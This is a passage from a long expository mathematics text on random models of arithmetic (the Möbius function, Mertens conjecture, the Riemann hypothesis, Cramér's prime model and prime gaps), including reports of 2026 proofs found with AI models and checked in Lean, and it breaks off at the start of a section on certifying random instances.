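| $10^{10}$ | −33,722 | 0.34 |
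| $10^{12}$ | 62,366 | 0.06 |

About 61% of whole numbers (a share of $6/\pi^2$) have no repeated prime factor, so the sum in the last row has about 608 billion nonzero terms, each $+1$ or $-1$.

### Coin tosses and the zeta function

In 1931 Arnaud Denjoy argued that the nonzero values of μ should behave like independent tosses of a fair coin. The sum up to x would then have a standard deviation of about 0.78√x. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that it reaches $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ in size is at most $2\exp(-x^{2\varepsilon}/2)$. For any positive ε, the total of these chances over all whole numbers x > X tends to zero as X grows. So by the union bound, a sum of coin tosses stays below $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ in size from some point on, with probability 1.

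The corresponding statement about M(x) is that for every ε > 0 there is a constant C with $|M(x)| \le C x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for all x. This is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 as a statement about the zeta function. When the complex number s has real part above 1,

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1-p^{-s}} .$$

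The sum equals the product because every whole number factors into primes in exactly one way. Riemann extended ζ to all complex numbers except 1. His hypothesis is that every zero of ζ with real part between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2.

The connection with M(x) comes from the reciprocal of ζ.

1. The reciprocal is the product of the factors $1 - p^{-s}$. When we multiply it out, each term takes $-p^{-s}$ from some set of different primes and 1 from all the others. The result is $\sum \mu(n)/n^s$.
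2. Writing each μ(n) as the step that M takes at n turns this sum into an integral, $\frac{1}{\zeta(s)} = s\int_1^\infty M(x)\,x^{-s-1}\,dx$.
3. If $|M(x)| \le C x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$, the integral converges whenever the real part of s is above 1/2 + ε, and it is finite there. But 1/ζ is infinite at every zero of ζ, so ζ has no zeros in that region. Since ε can be as small as we like, there are none to the right of 1/2.
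4. Riemann's functional equation relates ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s), and it makes the zeros in the strip symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2. So there are none to the left either.

Conversely, if all these zeros are on the line, then 1/ζ is finite everywhere to the right of it. J. E. Littlewood proved in 1912 that 1/ζ then grows very slowly there, which is enough to invert the integral and recover the bound on M(x).

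Zeros further to the right would make |M(x)| larger. If θ is the smallest number such that no zero has real part above θ, then for every ε > 0, |M(x)| is at most of order $x^{\theta+\varepsilon}$ and exceeds $x^{\theta-\varepsilon}$ for arbitrarily large x. The exponent θ can't be below 1/2, since ζ has zeros with real part 1/2.

### The Mertens conjecture

In 1897 Franz Mertens tabulated M(x) up to 10,000 and conjectured that |M(x)| < √x for all x above 1. Robert von Sterneck conjectured a stronger bound, √x/2 for x above 200, but a computation refuted it in 1963. Every computed value has satisfied Mertens's bound. Greg Hurst's 2016 computation covered all x up to $10^{16}$ and found that |M(x)|/√x stayed below 0.6 for x above 200.

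The coin model does not support this conjecture. A sum of coin tosses with standard deviation 0.78√x exceeds √x in absolute value about 20% of the time, and with probability 1 it does so for arbitrarily large x.

Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985, using the zeros of ζ. Suppose all the zeros in the strip are on the line and none is a repeated zero. (Otherwise M(x)/√x is unbounded and the conjecture fails anyway.) Then each zero ρ = 1/2 + it with t > 0 contributes a wave, and roughly

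$$\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{x}} \approx \sum_{t>0} \frac{2}{|\rho\,\zeta'(\rho)|}\cos(t \log x - \varphi_t),$$

where $\varphi_t$ is a fixed shift for each wave. The first wave, with t about 14.13, has height 0.18. The heights of later waves shrink so slowly that their total is infinite, so the sum would become large if enough waves peaked together.

Odlyzko and te Riele computed the first 2,000 zeros to about 100 decimal places and searched for values of log x at which many of the largest waves are nearly in phase. They proved that M(x)/√x exceeds 1.06 for some x and falls below −1.009 for others, but did not identify a specific x. Tadej Kotnik and te Riele later showed that some counterexample lies below about $e^{1.6 \times 10^{40}}$.

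Computation gave little sign that Mertens's conjecture was false because the waves depend on log x. By $x = 10^{16}$ the first wave has completed only about 83 cycles, and dozens of waves with unrelated frequencies take far longer to line up. The coin model gives the right exponent and correctly predicts that the conjecture fails, but it's a poor guide to finer details. Coin-toss sums have occasional peaks of order $\sqrt{x \log\log x}$, whereas Steven Gonek used the waves to conjecture that the peaks of M(x) are only of order $\sqrt{x}\,(\log\log\log x)^{5/4}$.

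### Random signs for the primes only

Denjoy's model does not follow the rule that μ(mn) = μ(m)μ(n) when m and n share no prime factor. In 1944 Aurel Wintner proposed a model that does, called a random multiplicative function. A coin toss assigns each prime the value +1 or −1. Every number without a repeated prime factor gets the product of its primes' values, and all other numbers get 0.

As with Dirichlet characters, the multiplication rule makes the signs dependent. But any two different numbers without repeated prime factors still have uncorrelated signs, because some prime divides only one of them, so the variance of the sum up to x is the same as for independent coin flips. Wintner proved that, with probability 1, these sums also stay within order $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$. The multiplication rule alone therefore does not raise the exponent above the one for independent signs.

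The dependence between the signs does affect the typical size of the sum. Harper proved that the average size is of order $\sqrt{x}/(\log\log x)^{1/4}$, so the sum is usually somewhat smaller than $\sqrt{x}$. At $x = 10^{12}$ the factor $(\log\log x)^{1/4}$ is only about 1.35. It arises because the coin tosses for the small primes affect the variance of the sum that the signs of the large primes then produce. A minority of outcomes for the small primes give a very large variance and account for much of the average variance, while most give a smaller one. The parity signs built from 13 bits were a much more extreme case of the same effect.

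The Möbius function is the outcome in which every prime gets −1. The outcome in which every prime gets +1 is equally likely, and its sum up to x is about 0.61x, with no cancellation. A theorem about most outcomes therefore can't bound M(x), and a proof has to use facts about the actual primes.

### Square-root bounds from geometry

For some other sums, mathematicians used the structure of the terms to prove square-root cancellation much earlier. In 1948, for example, André Weil proved a bound of $2\sqrt{p}$ for Kloosterman sums. Hendrik Kloosterman's bound, from 1926, was a multiple of $p^{3/4}$. For $p = 10{,}007$, $p^{3/4}$ is about 1,000, while Weil's bound is about 200.

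Weil's proof uses the curve $y^p - y = ax + b/x$. The coordinates belong to a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, multiply and divide. Counting the points on the curve over the fields with p, $p^2$, $p^3$ and so on elements leads to Kloosterman sums and their analogues in the larger fields. For each sum K there are two complex numbers α and β with

$$K = -(\alpha + \beta), \qquad \alpha\beta = p .$$

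Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. Here it means that α and β both have size $\sqrt{p}$, so K has size at most $2\sqrt{p}$. This bound requires controlling only two numbers, whereas the zeta function has infinitely many zeros.

Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary way to prove such bounds in 1969. Let f be a polynomial of odd degree with integer coefficients, and suppose p does not divide its leading coefficient. For each x from 0 to p − 1, take +1 if f(x) is a nonzero square modulo p, 0 if p divides f(x), and −1 otherwise. Stepanov's method bounds the sum of these values as follows.

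1. Construct a nonzero polynomial that has a zero of order m at every x with sign +1, where m is about $\sqrt{p}$. A zero of order m means, roughly, that the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives all vanish there.
2. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, even when we count each zero m times. With a careful construction, the degree is at most $m(p/2 + C\sqrt{p})$, where C depends only on the degree of f. So at most $p/2 + C\sqrt{p}$ values of x have sign +1.
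3. The same argument limits the number of −1 signs. The two counts add up to p, apart from a few zeros, so neither can be far below p/2.

The total of the signs is therefore at most a constant times $\sqrt{p}$. The argument needs only upper bounds on the two counts, because their sum is known. It doesn't carry over directly to M(x), because it depends on derivatives and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

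### From weak bounds to the quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The prime number theorem, proved in 1896, is equivalent to the statement that M(x)/x tends to zero. In 1958 Ivan Vinogradov and Nikolai Korobov found the method behind the best bound known before October 2026, which is of order

$$x \exp\!\left(-c\,\frac{(\log x)^{3/5}}{(\log\log x)^{1/5}}\right)$$

for some positive constant c. Cook (2026), in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the same expression for the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes. It improves on x by less than any fixed power of x. The table compares bounds on M(x) at $x = 10^{100}$, taking c = 1 and ignoring other constants and ε.

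| Basis of the bound | Order of the bound at $x = 10^{100}$ |
|---|---|
| Every term has size at most 1 | $10^{100}$ |
| Vinogradov and Korobov | $10^{92}$ |
| No zeros with real part above 7/8 | $10^{87.5}$ |
| Riemann hypothesis | $10^{50}$ |

In *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, Howlett (May 2026) wrote that hardly anyone was trying to solve the hypothesis. That August, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. This doesn't improve the exponent in the bound for M(x), because a single zero far to the right of the line would make M(x) large.

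An internal OpenAI model produced the first proof of a smaller exponent, in a collection of results released on 6 October 2026. As *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) states it, the theorem is that neither ζ nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. A Dirichlet L-function is the sum $\sum \chi(n)/n^s$ for a Dirichlet character χ, and carries information about primes in arithmetic progressions. A result of this kind with 7/8 or any other number below 1 is called a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

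In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) refined the proof but made little progress towards 1/2, lowering the limit from 0.875 to about 0.87489. This would change the third entry in the table from $10^{87.5}$ to $10^{87.49}$.

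### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the same statement for all Dirichlet L-functions. So for every ε > 0, M(x) is at most of order $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$.

Alpöge published the proof only as code for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the code has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks every logical step. A false proof could still get through if the formal statement were wrong, if the code proved some other statement or used an unproved assumption, or if the kernel had a bug.

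The Lean and Mathlib communities ruled these out within a day and certified the proof, as reported in their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reproduces it. In words, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this statement.

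Rubinstein compiled all the files and found that the theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written kernels also accepted the proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. The complete exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes, nearly five times the size of the original proof that no sequence of 1,161 signs keeps Erdős's sums within 2. In Sutherland's test, con-leche checked the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

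### How the argument works

The proof does not bound M(x) directly. It works with smoothed sums over primes, of which the simplest is

$$G(x) = \sum_{n \le x} \Lambda(n)\Big(\frac{x}{n} - 1\Big) - x\log x + (1+\gamma)x ,$$

where Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The last two terms subtract the expected size of the sum. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three steps: an upper bound on sums like G, a deduction that there are no zeros to the right of 1/2, and the functional equation, which then places all the zeros on the line.

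In the second step, each zero ρ in the strip contributes $x^\rho/(\rho(1-\rho))$ to G(x). If ρ has real part β, this is a wave in log x whose height grows like $x^\beta$. A wave goes up as well as down, so a zero far to the right should eventually push G above an upper bound, even if we have no lower bound. But many waves could combine so that the peaks cancel and only the troughs are large.

A theorem of Edmund Landau rules this out. Suppose that $G(x) \le Cx^\theta$ for all large x, with θ above 1/2, and let $g(x) = Cx^\theta - G(x)$. Since g is never negative for large x, Landau's theorem applies to the integral $\int g(x)x^{-s-1}dx$. If the integral's formula is finite at every real s above θ, then the integral converges for every complex s with real part above θ. The formula is finite at those real values because ζ has no real zeros between 0 and 1. So the integral converges throughout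 the region, and ζ can't have a zero there, since the formula would be infinite at that point.

*The centre of mass of the primes* (2026) gives an example of how much a one-sided inequality can imply. Let π(t) be the number of primes up to t, and let li(t) be the logarithmic integral, a standard estimate of π(t). The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that the integral of π(t) − li(t) from 2 to x is negative for all large x.

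Alpöge's proof gives an upper bound for positive combinations of sums like G, with an exponent as close to 1/2 as desired. It proves this bound only for x in certain ranges from Y to $Y^{3/2}$, with Y arbitrarily large, so the second step needs more than Landau's theorem.

Most of the difficulty is in proving this upper bound. The method adapts Stepanov's, replacing his polynomial with a determinant. The determinant's entries come from theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Chains of about $\sqrt{x}$ theta lifts take the place of Stepanov's zeros of order $\sqrt{p}$. *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (Axiom Math, 2026) summarises the method as giving upper and lower bounds for the determinant whose main terms agree. Comparing the remaining terms gives the one-sided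 estimate for a sum over primes.

Mathematicians have so far explained the analytic steps much better than this estimate. Rubinstein's 265-page draft, written with the help of several AI models, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality. But it reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright, though the Lean proof supplies the result. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation from a one-sided average over primes, but also leaves the main arithmetic bound unproved.

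If all the nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, the heights of the waves in G(x)/√x add up to about 0.046. The smoothed sum G(x) therefore always stays within about 0.046√x of log 2π, apart from a negligible term. Under this condition, G satisfies the kind of bound Mertens conjectured for M, which fails for M.

### The length of the proof

Denjoy's argument for expecting square-root cancellation fits in one paragraph. It applies both to Stepanov's sum of p signs, where a proof takes a few pages, and to M(x), where the first proof took 17 million lines. So a short argument for believing a bound is little guide to how long its proof must be.

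The first proof was also longer than it had to be. On 25 November, five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein reports that the shorter edition passed every check, including those by six kernels.

Deleting unused code could not have achieved this reduction. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that an automatic search for unused code in the original proof found at most about 8% to remove. The final argument took up only 6.6% of the code, and the rest built the mathematical tools it needed. But that 6.6% is more than a million lines, about fifteen times the length of the whole compact edition, so Sernau and colleagues must have shortened the argument as well as the tools. Both counts leave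 out Mathlib, which supplies the basic theory and is about a seventh as long as the original proof.

A proof that a computer can check in minutes may be of little use to a reader. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says the written version of the original proof is about 60,000 pages long. A readable proof can still be wrong. A 940-page human-written draft of a different proof appeared on the day of Alpöge's release, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

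### Square-root conjectures that remain open

The extended Riemann hypothesis concerns number fields, which are formed by adding roots of polynomials to the rational numbers. Each number field has a zeta function, with objects called ideals in place of the whole numbers. Ideals factor uniquely into prime ideals, so they have a Möbius function too. The hypothesis for a given field is equivalent to a square-root bound, up to $x^{\varepsilon}$, on the sum of that function over ideals of size at most $x$.

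On 29 November 2026 Axiom Math extended Alpöge's method to two large classes of number fields, the totally real fields and the CM fields. A field is totally real if every root of its defining polynomial is real. A CM field is obtained from a totally real field by adding the square root of an element that is negative under every embedding of the field in the real numbers. The field generated by the cube root of 2 belongs to neither class, because only one of the three cube roots of 2 is real.

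Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the hypothesis was still open for number fields in general on 1 December. The strongest result Cook lists for all number fields is that their zeta functions have no zeros with real part above about 0.87489. The grand Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same prediction for a much wider class of L-functions, is also open.

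## Cramér's random model of the primes and where it fails

Near a large number x, about one whole number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. In 1936 the Swedish mathematician Harald Cramér turned this density into a random model in which each whole number n from 3 upwards is "prime" with probability 1/log n, independently of the others. The model does not account for divisibility, so even numbers are about as likely to be "prime" as their odd neighbours. Some of its predictions are still very accurate.

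### What the model predicts

The number of model primes up to x is a sum of independent terms. Its mean is close to the logarithmic integral li(x), and its variance is the sum of $\frac{1}{\log n}\left(1-\frac{1}{\log n}\right)$, which is close to x/log x. At $x = 10^{12}$ the mean is about 37,607,950,000 and the standard deviation about 190,000. The true number of primes is 37,607,912,018, about 38,000 below the mean. With probability 1, the model count stays within order $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ of li(x) for every $\varepsilon > 0$. The same bound for the actual primes is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, which remains unproven.

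The number of model primes in an interval of length λ log x near x approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, so the interval contains exactly k of them with probability close to $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k/k!$. For λ = 1, about 37% of intervals contain none.

For longer intervals the model makes a stronger prediction. In an interval of length $(\log x)^A$ near x, the average count is $(\log x)^{A-1}$. By Bernstein's inequality, the chance that the count is off by a fraction δ is at most about $2\exp(-c\,\delta^2(\log x)^{A-1})$ for a constant c. When A is above 2, the exponent grows faster than log x, so the bound stays small even after a union bound over the roughly x = $e^{\log x}$ starting points. So with probability 1, every such interval with x large enough contains close to the average number.

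The chance that y numbers in a row all fail to be prime is about $(1-1/\log x)^y \approx e^{-y/\log x}$. With x starting points, we expect $x e^{-y/\log x}$ empty stretches, which falls to 1 at

$$y = \log^2 x .$$

Cramér suggested that the largest gaps between real primes near x are also about log² x. The prime 1,693,182,318,746,371 is followed by a gap of 1,132, which is 0.92 times log² x (about 1,230). *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models* (Banks, Ford and Tao, 2019) gives this as the highest ratio for x up to $10^{18}$, apart from a few tiny primes. *Frangible prime gaps* (2026) lists a longer gap of 1,220 after 80,873,624,627,234,849, but its ratio to log² x is only 0.80.

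### Pairs of primes

In the model, n and n + 1 are both prime with probability about 1/log² n, and so are n and n + 2. This predicts about 1,416,743,000 pairs of each type up to $10^{12}$. The only actual pair of the first type is 2 and 3, since one number in each pair is even. There are 1,870,585,220 pairs of the second type, the twin primes, so the model undercounts them by about a quarter.

We can correct the prediction one small prime p at a time. When p is odd, the probability that p divides neither n nor n + 2 is 1 − 2/p, because n must avoid two of the p possible remainders. For p = 2 the probability is 1/2, because n and n + 2 are both odd or both even. If divisibility of n and of n + 2 by p were independent, the probability would be $(1-1/p)^2$ for every p.

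| p | If independent | Actual | Ratio | Product of ratios so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | 15/16 | 1.406 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | 35/36 | 1.367 |

The product over all primes converges to 1.32032, twice the twin prime constant. Multiplying the model's figure by this product gives 1,870,559,868 pairs up to $10^{12}$. The true count differs by about 25,000, which is less than its square root of about 43,000.

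G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had published this prediction in 1923, thirteen years before Cramér's paper. Their general conjecture covers any finite set H of shifts. The number of n up to x for which every n + h is prime should be close to $\int_2^x dt/(\log t)^k$, where k is the size of H, multiplied by

$$\mathfrak{S}(H) = \prod_p \left(1-\frac{\nu_p}{p}\right)\left(1-\frac1p\right)^{-k},$$

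where $\nu_p$ is the number of different remainders that the shifts leave on division by p. For n and n + 6, the ratio at p = 3 is 3/2 instead of 3/4, so these pairs should be twice as common as twin primes. For n, n + 2 and n + 4 the factor at 3 is zero, and the only example is 3, 5, 7.

A number n is prime if no prime up to $\sqrt{n}$ divides it. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each of these primes, as if the divisibilities were independent, gives about $2e^{-\gamma}/\log n$, or 1.12/log n, where γ is Euler's constant. Using this product instead of 1/log n would be simpler but would overcount the primes by about 12%. Hardy and Littlewood knew of this problem. Their formula takes the density 1/log n from the prime number theorem and uses the small primes only to relate the shifted numbers to one another.

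The conjecture is unproved even for twin primes. The twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many such pairs, was still open in September 2026. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, and others soon reduced this to 246. *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026) reports that Weijie Su of OpenAI reduced it to 186 with an AI model. *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript by GPT-6 Astra, has the same date as Su's announcement. Su expects such improvements to stop before reaching 2, because sieve methods have trouble distinguishing numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number.

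### Why the Poisson prediction survives

Cramér's model is wrong about pairs of primes at almost every distance, but its Poisson prediction for short intervals seems to be right because the errors cancel on average. The factor $\mathfrak{S}$ is 0 for odd distances and averages 2 over even distances, so its overall average is 1, the value Cramér's model uses for every distance. Patrick Gallagher proved in 1976 that the average is 1 for sets of any fixed size, and used this to deduce the Poisson distribution from a uniform version of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture.

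For pairs within an interval of length H, however, the average is below 1 by about (log H)/H. Two primes are therefore slightly less likely to fall in the same short interval than independence would suggest, and the number of primes in such an interval varies less. Freiberg (2026), in *Biases in the distribution of primes in short intervals*, calculated the effect, again assuming a uniform Hardy–Littlewood conjecture. For intervals of 27 numbers up to $10^{12}$, which contain about one prime on average, independent coins give a 35.6% chance of no primes, while Freiberg's formula gives about 33%.

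The Poisson prediction fails altogether once λ grows fast enough. Jha (2026), in *The Poisson Tail Conjecture for primes in short intervals*, located the change, under similar assumptions, at

$$\lambda = \exp\!\left(c\sqrt{\log\log x\,\log\log\log x}\right).$$

The prediction holds with $c = 1/\sqrt{7}$ and fails for any fixed $c$ above $\sqrt{2}$. This scale grows more slowly than any power of $\log x$, whereas an earlier conjecture had extended the prediction almost to $\lambda = \log x$. Where the prediction fails, intervals without primes are more common than the predicted $e^{-\lambda}$.

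### Maier's theorem

In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the prediction for longer intervals is false. For every fixed A > 1 there is a constant δ > 0 such that infinitely many intervals of length $(\log x)^A$ contain at least (1 + δ) times the average number of primes, and infinitely many contain at most (1 − δ) times. This contradicts the model when A > 2.

The theorem comes from a bias in sieving. The numbers up to a million with no prime factor below 1,000 are 1 and the 78,330 primes between 1,000 and a million. The product of 1 − 1/p over the primes below 1,000 predicts about 81,000 such numbers, so the actual count is 3% lower. If we sieve the numbers up to $z^2$ by the primes up to z, the shortfall tends to 11% as z grows. The product gives the exact average count over all positions of the interval, but an interval that starts at zero is not typical.

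Maier found copies of this atypical interval among much larger numbers.

1. Let Q be the product of all primes up to z, so that log Q is about z. Make a table whose row r contains the numbers rQ + 1, rQ + 2, …, rQ + y. Let r run from R to 2R, where R is a fixed power of Q. The entries have size about x, with log x a constant multiple of z.
2. All the numbers in column j leave the same remainder j on division by Q. If j has a prime factor up to z, that prime divides the whole column, which then contains no primes.
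3. The other columns share the primes almost equally, by the prime number theorem for arithmetic progressions. The density of primes in each is therefore 1/log x divided by the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes up to z.
4. The average row contains y/log x primes, multiplied by the ratio of the true number of surviving columns to the number that the product predicts. At least one row has no more than this average, and at least one has no fewer.

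With y = $(\log x)^A$, the length y is $z^A$ apart from a constant factor, and the ratio in step 4 tends to a limit that depends only on A. For A between 2 and 3 it is

$$e^{\gamma}\,\frac{1+\log(A-1)}{A} .$$

This ratio is 0.89 at A = 2, reaches 1.01 near A = 2.76, and is 1.005 at A = 3. It keeps crossing 1 as A increases, though the deviations shrink very quickly. For an A where the ratio is below 1, we can get an excess by cutting longer rows with a ratio above 1 into pieces of length $(\log x)^A$. At least one piece is as dense as the average over all the pieces. The same method gives deficits.

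The exceptional intervals are rare. Assuming the Riemann hypothesis, Atle Selberg proved that almost all intervals contain close to the expected number of primes if their length grows faster than log² x. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) describes Maier's deviations as extremely small, but treats them as a reason to trust the model less.

### A larger constant for the largest gaps

In 1995 Andrew Granville applied the same idea to the largest gaps. He first discarded every number with a prime factor up to a limit slightly below log x, then modeled each remaining number with an independent coin toss, raising the probability so that the overall density was still 1/log x.

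Take an interval of length y, of order log² x, that starts at a multiple of all those small primes. Their limit is close to $\sqrt{y}$, so about y/log y numbers survive, while a typical interval of this length has 1.12 times as many. The chance that all of them fail is therefore about $e^{-y/(1.12\log x)}$ instead of $e^{-y/\log x}$. Only one starting point in Q is of this type, but Q is smaller than any fixed power of x, so there are still almost x of them on a logarithmic scale. Some of these intervals are empty until y reaches

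$$2e^{-\gamma}\log^2 x \approx 1.1229\,\log^2 x .$$

Cramér's constant of 1 is thus too small in this model, and other starting points could raise it further. Banks and colleagues examined that possibility with a model that replaces the coin flip for each number with random deletions. For each prime p, they choose one remainder at random and delete every number that leaves it when divided by p. A number n belongs to the random set if it survives for every p up to about $n^{0.56}$, a limit that gives the right density. The actual primes arise in a similar way, but the remainder is always 0 and the limit is $\sqrt{n}$.

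Different numbers no longer survive independently, since the same choice of remainders affects them all. With probability 1, the random set satisfies the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture with an error of order $x^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed set of shifts. Its largest gap depends on the smallest number of survivors that any choice of remainders for the primes up to about $\sqrt{y/\log y}$ can leave in an interval of length $y$.

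Choosing 0 every time leaves about y/log y numbers. Many number theorists believe that no choice leaves far fewer. If they are right, the model's largest gap is again about 1.1229 log² x. But the best proved lower bound on the number of survivors is only about 4y log log y/log² y, so the largest gap could exceed Granville's value by a factor of up to about log log x/(2 log log log x).

### Proved bounds on the largest gap

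The best proved upper bounds are much larger than log² x. Cramér showed that the Riemann hypothesis limits the gaps between primes below x to order $\sqrt{x}\,\log x$. The 2026 proof makes this bound unconditional, improving on the previous bound of $x^{0.525}$. Ignoring the constant factor, the new bound is about a billion for x near $10^{15}$, while the largest gap found there is about a thousand.

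Lower bounds on large prime gaps come from covering an interval with multiples of small primes. For example, each of 30k + 2, 30k + 3, 30k + 4, 30k + 5 and 30k + 6 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, so none of them is prime when k is at least 1. In general, we choose one remainder for each prime up to some limit, so that every number from 1 to H leaves the chosen remainder when divided by at least one of these primes. The Chinese remainder theorem then gives a run of H composite numbers. The resulting lower bound depends on how large H can be for a given limit.

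In the usual construction, most of the primes remove nearly all the positions, and each remaining position gets an unused prime of its own. *Long gaps between primes* (Ford, Green and colleagues, 2017) improved on this by using one prime to remove many remaining positions at once. In 2026, the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol improved on it further by choosing the early remainders at random with a bias towards 0. The bias makes it possible to calculate how often several composite numbers survive together, and later primes can then remove them in groups. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) explains this method.

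OpenAI's *Improved long gaps between primes* gives a still better bound, found by GPT-6 Astra and accompanied by a Lean proof. Its covering uses only primes up to about a third of log X and leaves some positions uncovered. Shifting the interval by a multiple of the product of those primes keeps the covered positions composite. The proof shows that some such shift also gives every uncovered position a larger prime factor. It assigns a non-negative weight to each shift and shows that the weighted average number of uncovered positions without such a factor is below 1. For any one shift, the number of these positions is a whole number, so it must be 0 for some shift.

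In the table, $\log_2$ means log log, $\log_3$ means log log log, and so on. Each bound is for the largest gap below X and holds up to a constant factor.

| Proof | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Robert Rankin, 1938 | $\log X\,\log_2 X\,\log_4 X/(\log_3 X)^2$ |
| Ford and colleagues | $\log X\,\log_2 X\,\log_4 X/\log_3 X$ |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | $\log X\,\log_2 X/\log_4 X$ |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | $\log X\,(\log_2 X)^2\log_4 X/(\log_3 X)^2$ |

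All four exceed the average gap, log X, by a factor smaller than any fixed positive power of log X. The predicted largest gap exceeds the average by a factor of log X.

### Looking for further structure

Each revision kept the assumption of independence but applied it to different objects, so that the known effect of small primes no longer contradicted it. Cramér assumed independence for whole numbers, Granville for the numbers left after a sieve, and Banks and colleagues for the remainders chosen at different primes. The predictions for the total count of primes and for typical short intervals hardly changed, because they average over many positions and distances. The predictions did change for particular patterns, such as twin primes, and for extreme intervals, which may lie at very unusual positions.

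The numerical check on twin primes is sensitive to small errors in the constant. An error of one part in 10,000 would have moved the predicted count up to $10^{12}$ by 187,000, more than seven times the observed discrepancy. But an accurate count of pairs is little evidence about the largest gaps between primes. At any size computers can reach, Granville's special intervals start at multiples of a number nearly as large as x, so a search would find very few of them. The record gaps up to $10^{18}$ are all below log² x, except among very small primes, and don't distinguish a constant of 1 from 1.12.

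Other theorems assume the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture without proving it. A sufficiently uniform form of the conjecture implies the Poisson distribution in the range that Jha covers. Banks and colleagues proved that a strong enough form also implies prime gaps of order at least log² x/log log x.

Among the first hundred million primes, a prime ending in 1 is followed by another ending in 1 only about 18.5% of the time, rather than 25%. Robert Lemke Oliver and Kannan Soundararajan drew attention to this bias in 2016 and explained it with the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, which was then more than ninety years old.

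Another kind of possible structure was an infinite sequence of exceptional zeros, which are real zeros of Dirichlet L-functions extremely close to 1. Banks and colleagues proved that if these existed, some choices of remainders would leave far fewer survivors than y/log y, and the ratio of the largest gap in their model to log² x would be unbounded. Nobody had found an exceptional zero, but they were not ruled out until the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026. The constant 1.1229 still depends on the unproved belief that no other choice of remainders leaves far fewer survivors than choosing 0 for every prime.

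## Certifying that a random instance is typical

Unlike the set of primes, a random matrix or a random logical formula comes from a known distribution, and we can often prove what most instances look like. But we need a certificate to show that a particular instance isn't one of the exceptions.

Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019), in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*, define what it means for an algorithm that computes an upper bound on a maximum to certify a value B. Its output must be at least the true maximum for every possible instance, and for most random instances it must be at most B, plus an error that vanishes as the instances grow. An algorithm that always output the typical maximum would fail the first condition, because some rare instances have a larger maximum.

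A bound near the typical value may have a certificate that a fast algorithm can find, as with a bound on the operator norm of a random matrix. It may instead have a short certificate that is easy to check but hard to find, or no short certificate at all.

### A quadratic form over sign vectors

Let W be a symmetric n-by-n matrix whose entries are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1/n (2/n on the diagonal). The task is to choose signs $s_1, \dots, s_n$ that maximise

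$$\frac1n \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

Physicists call this the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model and use it to study disordered magnets. It resembles the earlier game of reversing the rows and columns of a table, except that row i and column i must get the same sign.

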